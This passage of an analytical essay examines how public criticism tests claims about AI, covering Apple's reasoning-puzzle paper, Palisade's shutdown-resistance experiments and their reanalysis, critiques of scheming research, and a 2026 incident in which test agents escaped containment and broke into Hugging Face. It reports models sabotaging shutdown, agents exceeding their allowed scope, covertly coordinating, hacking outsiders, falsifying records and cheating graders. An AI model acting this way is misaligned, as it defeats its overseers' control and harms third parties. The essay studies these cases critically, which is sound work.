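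Lawsen had meant the paper as a joke. *Bluesky Thread* (Kellogg, 2025) quotes him calling it "obvious satire" and saying that a researcher told him many conference submissions are about as good. According to The Decoder, he found it scary how many people took it seriously.

### What readers took as authority

The Apple paper persuaded people in large part because of the company's name. Ruben Hassid, the founder of a tool that writes LinkedIn posts, wrote that "Apple just proved" reasoning models don't reason. His post got 12 million views, according to the blogger Zvi in *Give Me a Reason(ing Model)*. A reader explained in a comment under Zvi's article why specialists were less impressed. They saw a preprint with a student intern as lead author, from a company that AI researchers regard differently than the public does. They also knew that authors often exaggerate the importance of their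 work in preprints. Zvi blamed the paper's abstract for inviting the misleading coverage.

People also used the same details to make bad arguments against the paper. Some dismissed it because an intern had written it. Marcus, in *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, answered that she shared the lead with a researcher who had a PhD, that the team included the well-known Samy Bengio, and that the quality of the work was what mattered. Only the last point answers the objection, since the others replace weak credentials with stronger ones. Other people suspected Apple of belittling a technology in which it lagged. VentureBeat's *Do reasoning models really think or not* noted that the paper had come out just before Apple's annual developer conference. Apple may have had that motive, but it doesn't affect whether a model can solve the puzzle with eight disks.

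Anthropic's name accidentally gave Lawsen's reply more authority. The trade site RCR Wireless saw "C. Opus, Anthropic" in the list of authors and reported the reply as the company's rebuttal to Apple. Anthropic had built one of the tested models and could have known things that outsiders didn't, so the error made the reply look much better informed than it was. RCR Wireless corrected the article, *Anthropic fires back*, but kept the company in the headline, now with an asterisk. VentureBeat wrote that the change of format had "eliminated the collapse entirely", a stronger claim than Lawsen's few trials could support.

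Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, has criticised neural networks for decades. More than 150,000 people read his first essay on the Apple paper, and the Association for Computing Machinery republished it as *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*. In *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, he wrote that about 90,000 people had read his answers to the critics and that nobody had written a convincing reply. He guessed that the critics had none. The lack of a convincing reply is weak evidence for this, because most people who disagree with an essay never write a response.

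Willison skimmed the paper, saw enough good rebuttals to decide against studying it closely, and discounted Marcus's verdict because an earlier headline had already committed Marcus to one side. Many readers probably take the same shortcut. It saves time, but it would also have led Willison to discount Marcus where Marcus was right.

### Which objections held up

The River Crossing objection was correct. In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the puzzles with six or more pairs. They explained that a larger boat changes the structure of the puzzle, which indirectly admits that the original puzzles had no solution. They added that this didn't affect their main finding, because the models mostly failed at three pairs, a puzzle that can be solved in 11 moves.

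*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a different model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, using only solvable puzzles and running each ten times. Gemini easily handled the puzzles with a two-seat boat, including the three-pair puzzle that the models Apple tested had failed. It also solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a four-seat boat, but these are easier than their size suggests. Two complete pairs fit in the boat, so one pair can ferry the others across, one pair at a time, without separating anyone from their agent. Gemini had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a three-seat boat, where it had to split pairs up.

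The token limit explains only part of the Tower of Hanoi result. Shojaee and colleagues dropped puzzles with more than 12 disks. An eight-disk puzzle takes only 255 moves, or about 2,550 tokens, as Marcus had also argued, yet Shojaee and colleagues reported that the first wrong move typically came at around move 40. A model that stops early to save space leaves its list unfinished rather than making a wrong move. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked Gemini for only a few moves at a time, so it never had to write a long answer, and it still struggled at about eight disks. Their test is not quite decisive, because @scaling01 had already found that models did worse when the task was split up, as they lost track of their earlier moves and strategy.

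A small, constant chance of error on each move may explain more. DeepSeek-R1 solved the eight-disk puzzle, which takes 255 moves, 18.2 percent of the time. If it had the same independent chance of getting each move right, that chance was about 99.3 percent. The table applies this rate to puzzles of other sizes.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens needed to list them | Chance of a perfect list |
|---|---|---|---|
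| 5 | 31 | 310 | 81 percent |
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 43 percent |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 18 percent |
| 9 | 511 | 5,110 | 3 percent |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 0.1 percent |

A model with this error rate would seem to collapse between seven and ten disks even though it was no worse at any single move. But a steady error rate can't fully explain the results. Claude got past 100 moves with ten disks but failed before move 50 with twelve, so something about the larger puzzle made it worse from early on. Even if errors do accumulate this way, Apple was still right that the models can't reliably follow a known procedure, and the dispute is over whether to call that a failure of reasoning.

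Later systems did better. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) found that GPT-5-mini on its own solved 73 percent of a set of Tower of Hanoi puzzles of increasing size. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system of language models that completed a version with more than a million moves. The system split the work into tiny steps and checked each one by vote, so its success shows that designers can control the errors, though a single model may still make them. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) still describes a sharp collapse on long Tower of Hanoi puzzles, in a study that included GPT-5 Pro. The weakness is real, but the puzzle size at which it appears depends on the model and the setup, which is hard to reconcile with a fundamental barrier at eight disks.

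The two objections that led Apple to change its paper came from a pseudonymous account and a joke. The best answer to the token-limit argument came from Apple's researchers and Marcus, all of whom had a position to defend. Readers who judged these arguments by the reputation or motive of the people making them would have got at least one wrong. The joke's mistake also persisted after it was corrected. Lawsen had dropped the assumption that the test required the full sequence of moves at every step, but *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* repeated it in October 2025.

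### What a name does to a judgement

Authors' names also sway specialists, even when they can read the whole paper. In *Nobel and Novice*, Huber and colleagues (2022) asked researchers to review a finance manuscript by the economics Nobel laureate Vernon Smith and a little-known junior co-author. Of the reviewers who saw only Smith's name, 23 percent recommended rejection, compared with 48 percent of those who saw no name and 65 percent of those who saw only the co-author's.

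Taking a name into account can be rational, because a reviewer can't check everything in a manuscript and a laureate's past work is some reason to trust the unchecked parts. But a gap of 42 percentage points for identical text is very large. The experiment tested how people judge papers, not critiques. If the same bias applies to critiques, readers will give too little weight to an unknown student's correct objection and too much to a famous person's wrong one. The materials-discovery preprint, which leading economists had praised, shows how much harm trusting a famous person who is wrong can do.

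Expert sources also seem to make corrections on social media more persuasive, although the evidence comes from health. Vraga and Bode (2017) showed people a simulated feed with a false claim about the Zika virus. A single correction from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention reduced false beliefs, but one from an ordinary user did not. A meta-analysis by Walter and colleagues (2020) also found that corrections of health misinformation worked better when they came from experts. No public agency has comparable standing on AI, and critics of AI claims can often post code to support their criticism. Nobody seems to have tested whether readers believe an unknown critic who posts working code over a famous one who doesn't.

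### Who talks about bad papers

*Online Engagement with Retracted Articles* (Dambanemuya, Vincent and colleagues, 2024) compared who tweeted about 3,847 retracted articles with who tweeted about similar articles that had not been retracted. The tweets date from 2011 to 2019 and cover science in general. The researchers used profile descriptions to sort users into academics, health practitioners, science communicators, bots and members of the public. Members of the public tweeted most about the retracted articles, while academics tweeted most about the others.

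This doesn't mean that the public finds more errors, because most tweets about papers are not critical. Dambanemuya and colleagues looked for criticism by counting tweets with words such as "error", "fake" and "misconduct". Before retraction, 5.0 percent of tweets about the retracted articles contained one of these words, against 2.4 percent for the comparison articles. The words are a rough guide, since the list includes "peer review", which people also use as praise. The study doesn't break these early tweets down by type of user, so it doesn't show whether academics or others raise doubts first.

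Likes on tweets about retracted articles suggest that people listen more to academics than to members of the public or bots after a retraction. Academics posted about 20 percent of their tweets about these articles after the retraction, but those tweets received 42 percent of the likes, nearly three times as many per tweet as before. For members of the public, the ratio was only about 1.3. Some of the academics' increase would have happened anyway, since their later tweets about the comparison articles also got more likes, by a factor of about 1.8. Bots posted more than half of their tweets after the retraction, usually to announce it, and got few likes for them.

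The categories fit AI badly. The researchers counted people as members of the public if their profiles didn't clearly put them in another group. That could easily include an engineer who trains models but doesn't mention it, or a pseudonymous user like @scaling01.

### Expertise and follower counts

Schaeffer and colleagues argue that disputes on social media can become popularity contests, in which a critic's reach counts for more than the argument. They also point out that these disputes leave out researchers who don't use the platforms. They offer no measurements, and the Apple case supports them only in part. Hassid's post, which was wrong about what the paper had proved, reached far more people than any careful objection is known to have reached. But Apple's researchers revised their experiments because critics had counted tokens and identified an impossible puzzle, and neither objection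 depended on the critic being famous. Follower counts probably determine which criticism most people hear, but a good test can still lead researchers to revise their work. Measuring the effect of reach properly would require comparing critics who had equally good evidence but audiences of very different sizes.

Deferring to experts instead also has drawbacks. Schaeffer and colleagues describe junior researchers who fail to reproduce a renowned laboratory's result and assume the mistake must be their own. They also note that researchers can dismiss an informal critique of their flawed paper because the paper passed peer review. Still, most readers who can't test a claim themselves have no better option, and an expert's doubt deserves more weight than a popular stranger's.

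A critic's expertise helps readers least when experts disagree about what a result means. Marcus thinks that a system that can't carry out a simple procedure can't be trusted with harder problems. Lawrence Chan of METR replied in *Beware general claims about generalizable reasoning* that a model that can write a program to solve the puzzle understands it in a useful sense, and that people also rely on shortcuts. Both have relevant expertise and largely agree about what the models did, so readers have to decide which ability they care about. The eight-disk result should worry someone who wants a model to carry out a long procedure without tools much more than someone who will let it write code.

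## Does public critique work differently for claims about AI safety?

Disputes about AI safety often begin with what a model's behaviour means, which is the question the dispute over Apple's puzzles ended on. A safety claim is usually about why a system misbehaved and whether it would do so again with more at stake, and critics can't answer either question by finding a duplicated exam problem.

Critics of safety claims also have less evidence they can check, because much of it appears in system cards and incident reports, where a company describes tests that outsiders can't rerun. For example, OpenAI reported in the GPT-4 system card that the model tried to hire a worker on TaskRabbit, an errands website, to solve a CAPTCHA (a puzzle that keeps bots off websites), and posed as a blind person. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) points out that a researcher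 had suggested TaskRabbit and browsed the site for the model, which couldn't do so itself. OpenAI has not published the prompts or the transcript, so outsiders can't tell whether the researcher also encouraged the lie.

### Palisade's shutdown test

Outsiders could rerun one well-known safety test. In May 2025 Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies how people might lose control of AI, announced that some models had sabotaged their own shutdown. Palisade gave each model a set of simple maths problems. Partway through, the model received a notice that its computer was about to shut down, which would stop it from finishing.

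The newsletter *Import AI 414* (Clark, 2025) reported that OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs, OpenAI's codex-mini in 30, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in 9 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 3. It also quoted Palisade's statement that, as far as Palisade knew, nobody had previously seen models do this "despite explicit instructions to the contrary". A reader could easily conclude that o3 had defied a direct order 79 times.

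*Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2025) made clear in July that the 79 runs came from a version of the test in which nobody had told the model to allow the shutdown. When Palisade added the instruction "allow yourself to be shut down", three OpenAI models still sabotaged the shutdown in some runs, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini complied every time.

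Critics had objected that even this version gave the models conflicting orders, because a model that allowed the shutdown could not complete its task. Palisade tested the objection with four clearer prompts. In the firmest, allowing shutdown took priority over any other instruction. Resistance fell, but codex-mini still prevented shutdown in 47 percent of runs when instructed to allow shutdown even if its task was unfinished.

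Oddly, that is higher than codex-mini's rate of 30 percent in May, when it had no such instruction. Palisade had changed the setup in between, and the change with the largest effect was moving the instruction from the user's message to the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions. The rates therefore mean little outside the setup that produced them.

Schlatter and colleagues also told the models that they would never run again after the shutdown. Resistance rose substantially in every model, which might suggest a drive to survive, but the researchers conceded that the prompt was unrealistic and that the models had probably recognised it as fiction. They also said they could not be certain why the models resisted, and that current models posed no significant threat. OpenAI does not show users its models' step-by-step reasoning, so Palisade had to ask the models afterwards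 why they had resisted, and some misreported their own instructions.

### Google DeepMind's reanalysis

Google DeepMind's researchers built a similar test for *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times in each version. They could read what Gemini wrote while it was deciding.

| What the researchers told Gemini | Runs in which it complied |
|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about a shutdown | 7 percent |
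| A shutdown notice may come, and it must comply | 84 percent |
| Complying takes precedence over the maths problems | 100 percent |
| The same, and a newer model will replace it | 100 percent |
| To shut down only after it has submitted its answers | 100 percent |

The 7 percent seems to conflict with Palisade's result because the two groups counted different things. Palisade counted successful sabotage of the shutdown, which it found in 9 of 100 runs. Google DeepMind counted anything other than immediate compliance as a failure, including a quick look through the files. The tests were not identical, but Gemini resisted in 9 percent of runs by Palisade's measure and 93 percent by Google DeepMind's.

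Whenever Gemini failed to comply despite the advance warning, its reasoning mentioned a need to finish the task or save its progress. In 89 percent of those failures, the reasoning also expressed uncertainty about whether the shutdown notice was part of the real puzzle. The researchers concluded that ambiguous instructions caused the failures. The clarified instructions also worked on OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, which made no attempt to avoid shutdown in 500 runs.

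Gemini had no failures in 1,000 runs, so its true failure rate on that prompt is probably below 0.3 percent. It may fail more often on other prompts. In Google DeepMind's own test, Palisade's clarified prompts were less effective than DeepMind's. The researchers accepted that resistance could return in a modified test and that their results did not rule out a mild preference for survival. They also said that Palisade had found a legitimate concern, though they saw it more as a risk of accidents than of models pursuing their own agenda.

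Google had an interest in this conclusion, since Gemini was one of the models Palisade tested. But the same experiments made OpenAI's models look better too, and an unpaid critic got similar results. In a comment on Palisade's post, this critic suggested that the models had learned in training to finish anything that resembled a graded task. The critic rewrote the prompt so that a shutdown earned points. O3 then avoided shutdown in none of 100 runs, and codex-mini in one. The o3 result is the better evidence, because the critic had adjusted the wording by trial and error on codex-mini.

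Another commenter, replying to Google DeepMind, thought that the reanalysis missed the point. Safety researchers have long worried about instrumental convergence, the idea that some subgoals, such as staying switched on, help with almost any goal. The commenter argued that a model that resists shutdown to finish some maths problems is already reasoning this way, and that its obedience to a clear order shows only that it gives orders more weight for now. One of the researchers answered that protecting a single task differs from a general tendency towards self-preservation, and that the experiment was not evidence of that tendency. Neither disputed the numbers, but they disagreed about whether protecting a single task is likely to lead to general self-preservation as models take on longer tasks, which no test with a few maths problems can show.

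*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) separates three claims that people tend to merge: that some current systems resist shutdown in some situations, that some future systems will, and that those future systems will do so even when this would lead to an existential catastrophe. Palisade's experiments directly support only the first claim. Most of the results for twelve of the models it tested could count as evidence against widespread resistance.

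Public criticism worked fairly well here. Within about six weeks of the announcement, critics had identified a plausible flaw and Palisade had tested it. Both Palisade and Google DeepMind ended up making narrower claims than "AI wants to live" or "nothing happened". This was possible because Palisade released its transcripts and later its code, and because anyone could pay to query the models. For BlueDot's *Shutdown resistance revisited*, a course participant set out to repeat the whole setup in a week.

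### The comparison with ape language

Summerfield and his colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, made a broader complaint in July 2025 about research on scheming, in which an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals that conflict with what people want. They thought this research was repeating the mistakes of scientists who tried to teach apes language in the 1960s and 1970s.

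Those scientists had impressive anecdotes. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and reportedly signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan. The psychologist Herb Terrace then recorded every exchange between his own chimpanzee, Nim, and Nim's trainers. He found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting Nim to make the right signs. Nim's famous 16-sign "sentence" was mostly a repeated demand for an orange, and he may just have learned that signing frantically brought food sooner. Funders withdrew after Terrace published his findings.

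Summerfield and colleagues criticized scheming research for relying on anecdotes, often lacking hypotheses and control conditions, having no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and describing models in language that implied human motives. In a study of models cheating at chess, for example, the definition of a hack included unexpected moves, which might just have been bad moves. They accepted the study's main claim about o3, which tried to rewrite the board in 74 percent of games. They also noted that one preprint used "pretending" or a variant of it 137 times.

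In their comment on shutdown tests, they gave a similar explanation before Google DeepMind did. Suppose a researcher tells a model to recommend one dessert and also tells it that another is better. The model may waver between the two, and nobody would call this a threat to humanity. On this view, shutdown tests look frightening mainly because of the story around them.

The comparison fits Palisade's first version, in which the model had a task and no instruction about shutdown, better than the later ones. A model that kept recommending the wrong dessert after a clear order would be disobedient, and disobedience matters more when the order is to shut down. Summerfield and colleagues also compare a model to an actor who plays a gangster on stage without becoming violent. But an AI agent with access to real computers can do damage while playing a part, whether or not it has harmful goals.

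Anecdotes also have a legitimate use, since one good example is enough to show that something can happen. In one study, a model managing a fictional stock portfolio traded on inside information and then hid this from its manager. The researchers offered this only as an existence proof and said they could not estimate how often it would happen. Such examples become misleading when other people cite them as typical behaviour.

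Summerfield and colleagues wrote that scheming might be possible and even likely in future models, and that they wanted better methods because the risk was serious. A year later, according to Moody's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026), an agent in one of their own institute's cybersecurity tests tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented human identities to win over a maintainer. This shows that such behaviour can affect real people, though it doesn't settle whether words like "scheming" describe it well.

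### Arguing about "rogue"

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI announced that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been running them on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether models can exploit known software flaws, and had loosened their usual safeguards. News reports said the models had gone "rogue".

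Experts quickly disputed whether "rogue" was the right word. In *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), the cybersecurity professor Alan Woodward said that the agent had done what it was asked and had cheated to do it. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, said in the same article that it was rogue in the sense that it had gone far beyond what OpenAI intended. Oli Buckley, another cybersecurity professor, compared it to a dog sent to fetch a ball by someone who had left the garden gate open. He told Live Science's *No, OpenAI's models didn't go 'rogue' when they broke into Hugging Face* that the word implied motives for which there was no evidence, but that security professionals should take the models' capabilities seriously.

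In *Going rogue*, Haggstrom accepted nearly all of Buckley's facts but called his framing deeply misleading. In a well-known thought experiment, an AI told to make paperclips destroys the world to make more of them. By Buckley's definition, this AI never goes rogue, because it never abandons its assigned goal. These commentators disagreed mostly about a definition. The models were dangerous in Hobbhahn's sense whether or not they had goals of their own.

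Some of the criticism did make factual claims. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Did OpenAI’s new model go rogue*, argued that breaking into servers was exactly what ExploitGym systems were designed to do, and that the real problem was OpenAI's sloppiness. Others suspected a marketing stunt. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* called this ridiculous, since OpenAI had failed to notice the attack for several days and law enforcement had become involved. Hugging Face had also disclosed the break-in on 16 July, before it knew who was responsible, so the disclosure was unlikely to be part of an OpenAI marketing campaign.

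Nobody outside OpenAI could test much more than this. Joshua Saxe, a security entrepreneur who criticised the company's precautions, told Stokel-Walker that he did not know the details of its setup and wanted it to share more.

### What METR found

Five weeks after the announcement, two investigators from METR and one from Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They had spent six days at OpenAI with access to its records, examining about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had sent one another.

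OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from each other, but about 1,200 of them found a shared message board and about 700 joined the attack. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored, because they believed that a grader would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained by cheating. Early reports said, and most people assumed, that they were there to steal the test's answers, but METR found that they had already worked out a way to produce the answers within hours of setting up the board. OpenAI was not checking transcripts for cheating, so the agents could have submitted those answers and received full marks without touching Hugging Face.

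The findings count against parts of both popular accounts. The agents were still trying to pass the test, so Buckley was right that they had not replaced their goal with a sinister one. But their instructions limited them to one specific flaw in an assigned target and stated that any other approach would fail, so Newport was wrong to treat the attack as the kind of hacking the test called for. Of the 533 agents already established on the board before the attack, more than 90 percent joined it, although they acknowledged in their written reasoning that it was out of scope and unethical. Buckley's comparison to a dog that does not know the park is off limits therefore does not fit them.

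Summerfield and colleagues stress that a model's written reasoning is not a perfect guide to why it acts. The test also contributed to the behaviour. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of its tasks are impossible to solve in the intended way, and the agents that started looking for a way to cheat usually had one of those tasks. A researcher told the investigators that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases, which may explain why they followed one another's requests.

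### What access did not provide

OpenAI set the terms of the investigation. The agreed scope left out the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, how the behaviour arose in training, and whether it was part of a wider pattern. OpenAI could redact non-public information and allowed the report to include no more than thirty direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning. METR said OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, apart from redactions flagged in the text. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 of free computing credits for the analysis. It also admitted that, while drafting, it had considered whether a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future.

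The investigators could not read so much text, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. It made mistakes and often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reviewing. In one case it did not state explicitly that an agent's conduct was plainly malicious. METR could not rule out that the model had deliberately misled the investigators. About 7 percent of the transcripts contained records that the agents had falsified, though the cases METR found were small and obvious.

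These limits gave critics a specific objection. Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, complained that the investigators could not examine the restrictions OpenAI had placed on its agents. This is a fair point because poor restrictions are central to his explanation. But he also wrote that the agents were coordinating as instructed, which contradicts METR's finding that OpenAI meant to isolate them. He mocked a congressman for claiming that the agents had a leader and "kamikaze" members. The congressman's language was lurid, but METR did find that some agents coordinated hundreds of others and that some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group.

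In a comment on the forum version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, a reader blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms and asked for the kind of access that American transport accident investigators get. METR also wants broader access. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports METR as saying that a full inquiry should try to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and assess whether the planned fixes would work, which could take months.

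### False alarms and missed dangers

People who judge a safety claim can make two mistakes, and the costs may be very unequal. Suppose a precaution wastes an amount *F* if the danger is not real, and skipping it costs *M* if the danger is real. If the chance that the danger is real is *p*, the precaution is worth taking when

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If a missed danger would do 99 times as much harm as a false alarm, a precaution is worth taking when the chance of danger is above 1 percent. If the harms are equal, the threshold is 50 percent. This rule helps decide when to take precautions, but it doesn't settle what to believe, so a 2 percent chance that models have a survival drive could justify monitoring that takes little effort but would not justify telling people that models have one.

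False alarms can lead to bad policy. Klonick (2026) argues in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* that self-serving hype about the Hugging Face attack steers regulators towards the wrong fixes. Safety groups also take their findings directly to governments. Palisade Research reports in *Help keep AI under human control* that it briefed dozens of policymakers in a year, including members of Congress, and that its shutdown research served as a "compelling, concrete example". An official who remembers the 79 runs out of 100 but not the missing instruction has a distorted picture of the evidence, even if the general worry is sound.

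Dismissing a real danger gives it time to grow. Haggstrom notes that, after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had escaped tests and hacked outsiders, the earliest in April. OpenAI's agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May. They had also taken over an old German-language wiki, and Moody writes that OpenAI apparently knew about this for months without disclosing it. Public critics did not know about these incidents, so they could not respond by pressing for better containment.

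The investigators' opinions should be judged separately from their findings. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three, wrote on her blog Planned Obsolescence that the attack was a major warning shot and might be the last. According to Moody, she also thought it felt more than halfway from earlier cheating incidents to a full AI takeover. She had seen far more of the evidence than most people, so her alarm deserves some weight. But nobody can check "halfway" against the transcripts, as they could in principle check the count of 700 agents.

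The cause of the misbehaviour matters more for some precautions than for others. OpenAI needed stronger containment and closer monitoring whether its agents had gone rogue or its staff had been careless, so it had no reason to wait for that argument to end. Developers will find it harder to choose changes to training without knowing the cause. If ambiguous instructions explain shutdown resistance, they can write clearer ones and train models to ask when orders conflict. If models are learning to protect themselves, clearer instructions might only hide the problem until a situation arises that the instructions don't cover.

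## What happens to trust after a correction?

A correction can change what readers think of the claim, of whoever made it, and of the whole field. One reader may stop believing that a model solved a famous problem but still trust the company's next announcement. Another may conclude from the same evidence that AI can't do mathematics at all.

Trust can fall without becoming better placed. In an invented example, a company makes 100 claims, 80 of them sound. A reader who accepts every claim will be wrong about 20. After a scandal, one reader starts rejecting 20 claims at random. This reader rejects about 16 sound claims and still accepts about 16 unsound ones, and so is wrong about 32. Another reader learns what to look for and rejects 15 unsound claims and 5 sound ones, and so is wrong about only 10. Both readers now accept 80 claims in 100, so a survey of how much they trust the company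 would show the same drop for each.

### Ten problems that somebody had already solved

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed thousands of problems before he died in 1996, some minor and others central to their fields. Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester has collected more than a thousand of them at erdosproblems.com, where he marks each as open or solved.

In October 2025, Mehtaab Sawhney of Columbia University noticed that problem 339 looked too easy to be open. He asked ChatGPT, which pointed him to a published solution, according to Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?*. He and Mark Sellke, a mathematician who had recently gone on leave to join OpenAI, then used ChatGPT to find existing solutions to nine more problems and partial solutions to another eleven.

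OpenAI's staff described this accurately at first. Around 11 October, Sébastien Bubeck posted that GPT-5 was superhuman at literature search and had "solved" problem 339 by realising that somebody had solved it 20 years earlier. eWeek's *Math-etic! GPT-5’s Math ‘Breakthrough’ Gets F-Minus for Hype* (2025) traces how the claim then grew. Sellke wrote that GPT-5 had identified ten problems "listed as open", which was literally true. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, changed this to solutions to ten "previously unsolved" problems that had "all been open for decades". Bubeck also posted about the ten problems, using the phrase "found solutions", which The Decoder called ambiguous, pointing out that he knew what GPT-5 had contributed. Marcus's *Erdosgate* reports that about 100,000 people viewed Bubeck's post.

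Bloom replied on X that the announcement was "a dramatic misrepresentation". GPT-5 had found papers he did not know about, and "open" on his site meant only that he did not know of a paper that solved the problem. *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?* (Nusca, 2025) reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the episode "embarrassing". Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, joked that OpenAI's researchers had been "hoisted by their own GPTards". Both men worked for OpenAI's competitors, but Bloom's correction was right whatever their motives.

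Weil's and Bubeck's posts soon disappeared, and OpenAI staff who had spread the claim apologised. Bubeck later wrote that his posts had caused "a lot of unnecessary confusion" and that he had been excited about literature search all along. Marcus said he knew nobody who believed this. Bubeck's post from the previous week is fairly good evidence that he understood what GPT-5 had done, but it doesn't excuse the later wording, because someone who saw only the later post couldn't tell which meaning he intended.

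### How far the correction should have lowered trust

The correction refuted nearly all of Weil's claim but not the original claim about literature search. Bloom himself called that ability "useful and impressive enough".

Readers also had reason to trust OpenAI's announcements less, though one bad claim justifies only a limited drop. Suppose half of all companies are careful and 5 percent of their claims are misleading, while the other half are careless and 30 percent of theirs are. The chance that a company's first claim is misleading is 17.5 percent. If it is, there is an 86 percent chance that the company is careless, but the chance that its next claim is misleading rises only to 26 percent. A sensible reader would want more evidence next time but still expect most of the company's claims to be reliable.

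The episode provided the least evidence about what AI could do in mathematics. Bloom had shown that ten solutions were old, and nobody had tested whether GPT-5 or a later model could produce new ones. Some commentators still drew broader conclusions. Olson (2025), in *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check*, called the mistake the latest sign that OpenAI's path to superintelligent machines was "looking ever fuzzier". She also wrote that the model had presented other people's answers as its own, which doesn't match Bloom's account that the model found references.

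In *OpenAI Researcher Forced to Delete “Embarrassing” Tweet Claiming Huge Breakthrough*, Landymore advised readers to take every industry claim of an AI breakthrough with a grain of salt. That is good advice if it means checking the claim, but bad advice if readers conclude that such claims are always false.

### What AI proved in the following year

AI produced new mathematics less than three months later. The people involved had learned to check the literature first, partly from their own mistakes. On Christmas morning, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, announced that a language model had solved problem 333. Within hours, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled it in a 1977 paper. Barreto called this "quite gut-wrenching" and asked everyone on the site to search the literature more carefully, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to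 AI* (2026).

In early January 2026 Barreto and his friend Liam Price used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve problem 728, which asks when certain numbers are divisible by others. Aristotle, a system from the startup Harmonic, produced a version of the proof that a computer could check. This time a forum member who had often found earlier solutions to problems credited to AI looked for one and found none. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes it as the first Erdős problem recognised as solved autonomously by an AI system with no earlier solution in the literature. It also reports that the mathematician Terence Tao vouched for the proof's autonomy, which helped people agree on this.

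These early successes were modest. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) calls them low-hanging fruit and notes that problem 397, also credited to AI, had appeared in a Chinese team selection test in 2012. In February, Scientific American wrote that AI was "still nowhere near being able to solve major open problems". That was a reasonable reading of the evidence at the time, and it held for about three months.

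On 20 May OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among *n* points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős thought the maximum grew only slightly faster than *n*, with an exponent that approaches 1 as *n* increases. The model used ideas from algebraic number theory to build arrangements with at least *n*^(1 + δ) such pairs, for infinitely many values of *n* and some fixed δ above zero. Any fixed δ above zero refutes the conjecture, and Will Sawin of Princeton then showed that δ can be 0.014.

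Larger results followed. In July Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Astra Solved Decades-Old Math Problems For $2,000* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced ten more results in August, including a disproof of Connes's rigidity conjecture and the first improvement since 1978 to the bound on how densely spheres can be packed in high dimensions. On 8 September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. On 20 November Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, which limits how irregularly the prime numbers are spread. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that the proof runs to about 17 million lines of code and that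 two organisations behind the proof-checking software endorsed it the next day.

Anyone who concluded in October 2025 that AI could only look up existing mathematics turned out to be badly wrong within a year. Bloom never claimed that AI was so limited, and he now describes the solutions to the unit distance problem and two other problems as "a watershed moment".

### Why suspicion was still useful

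Bloom's warning about the word "solved" also remained useful in May 2026, when a Google DeepMind team announced that its agent had resolved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) found that the nine statements covered seven problems, four of which the agent had unambiguously resolved. In other cases it had settled only parts of a problem or a variant of it.

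Counting successes also doesn't show how often AI fails. Adamczewski and Bloom quote Tao's complaint that "successes are announced and failures are not". To fix this, Bloom chose in advance 68 conjectures he considered among the hardest and most interesting still open, and they gave five models one attempt at each, with a $300 budget per attempt. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved two, and the other four models resolved none.

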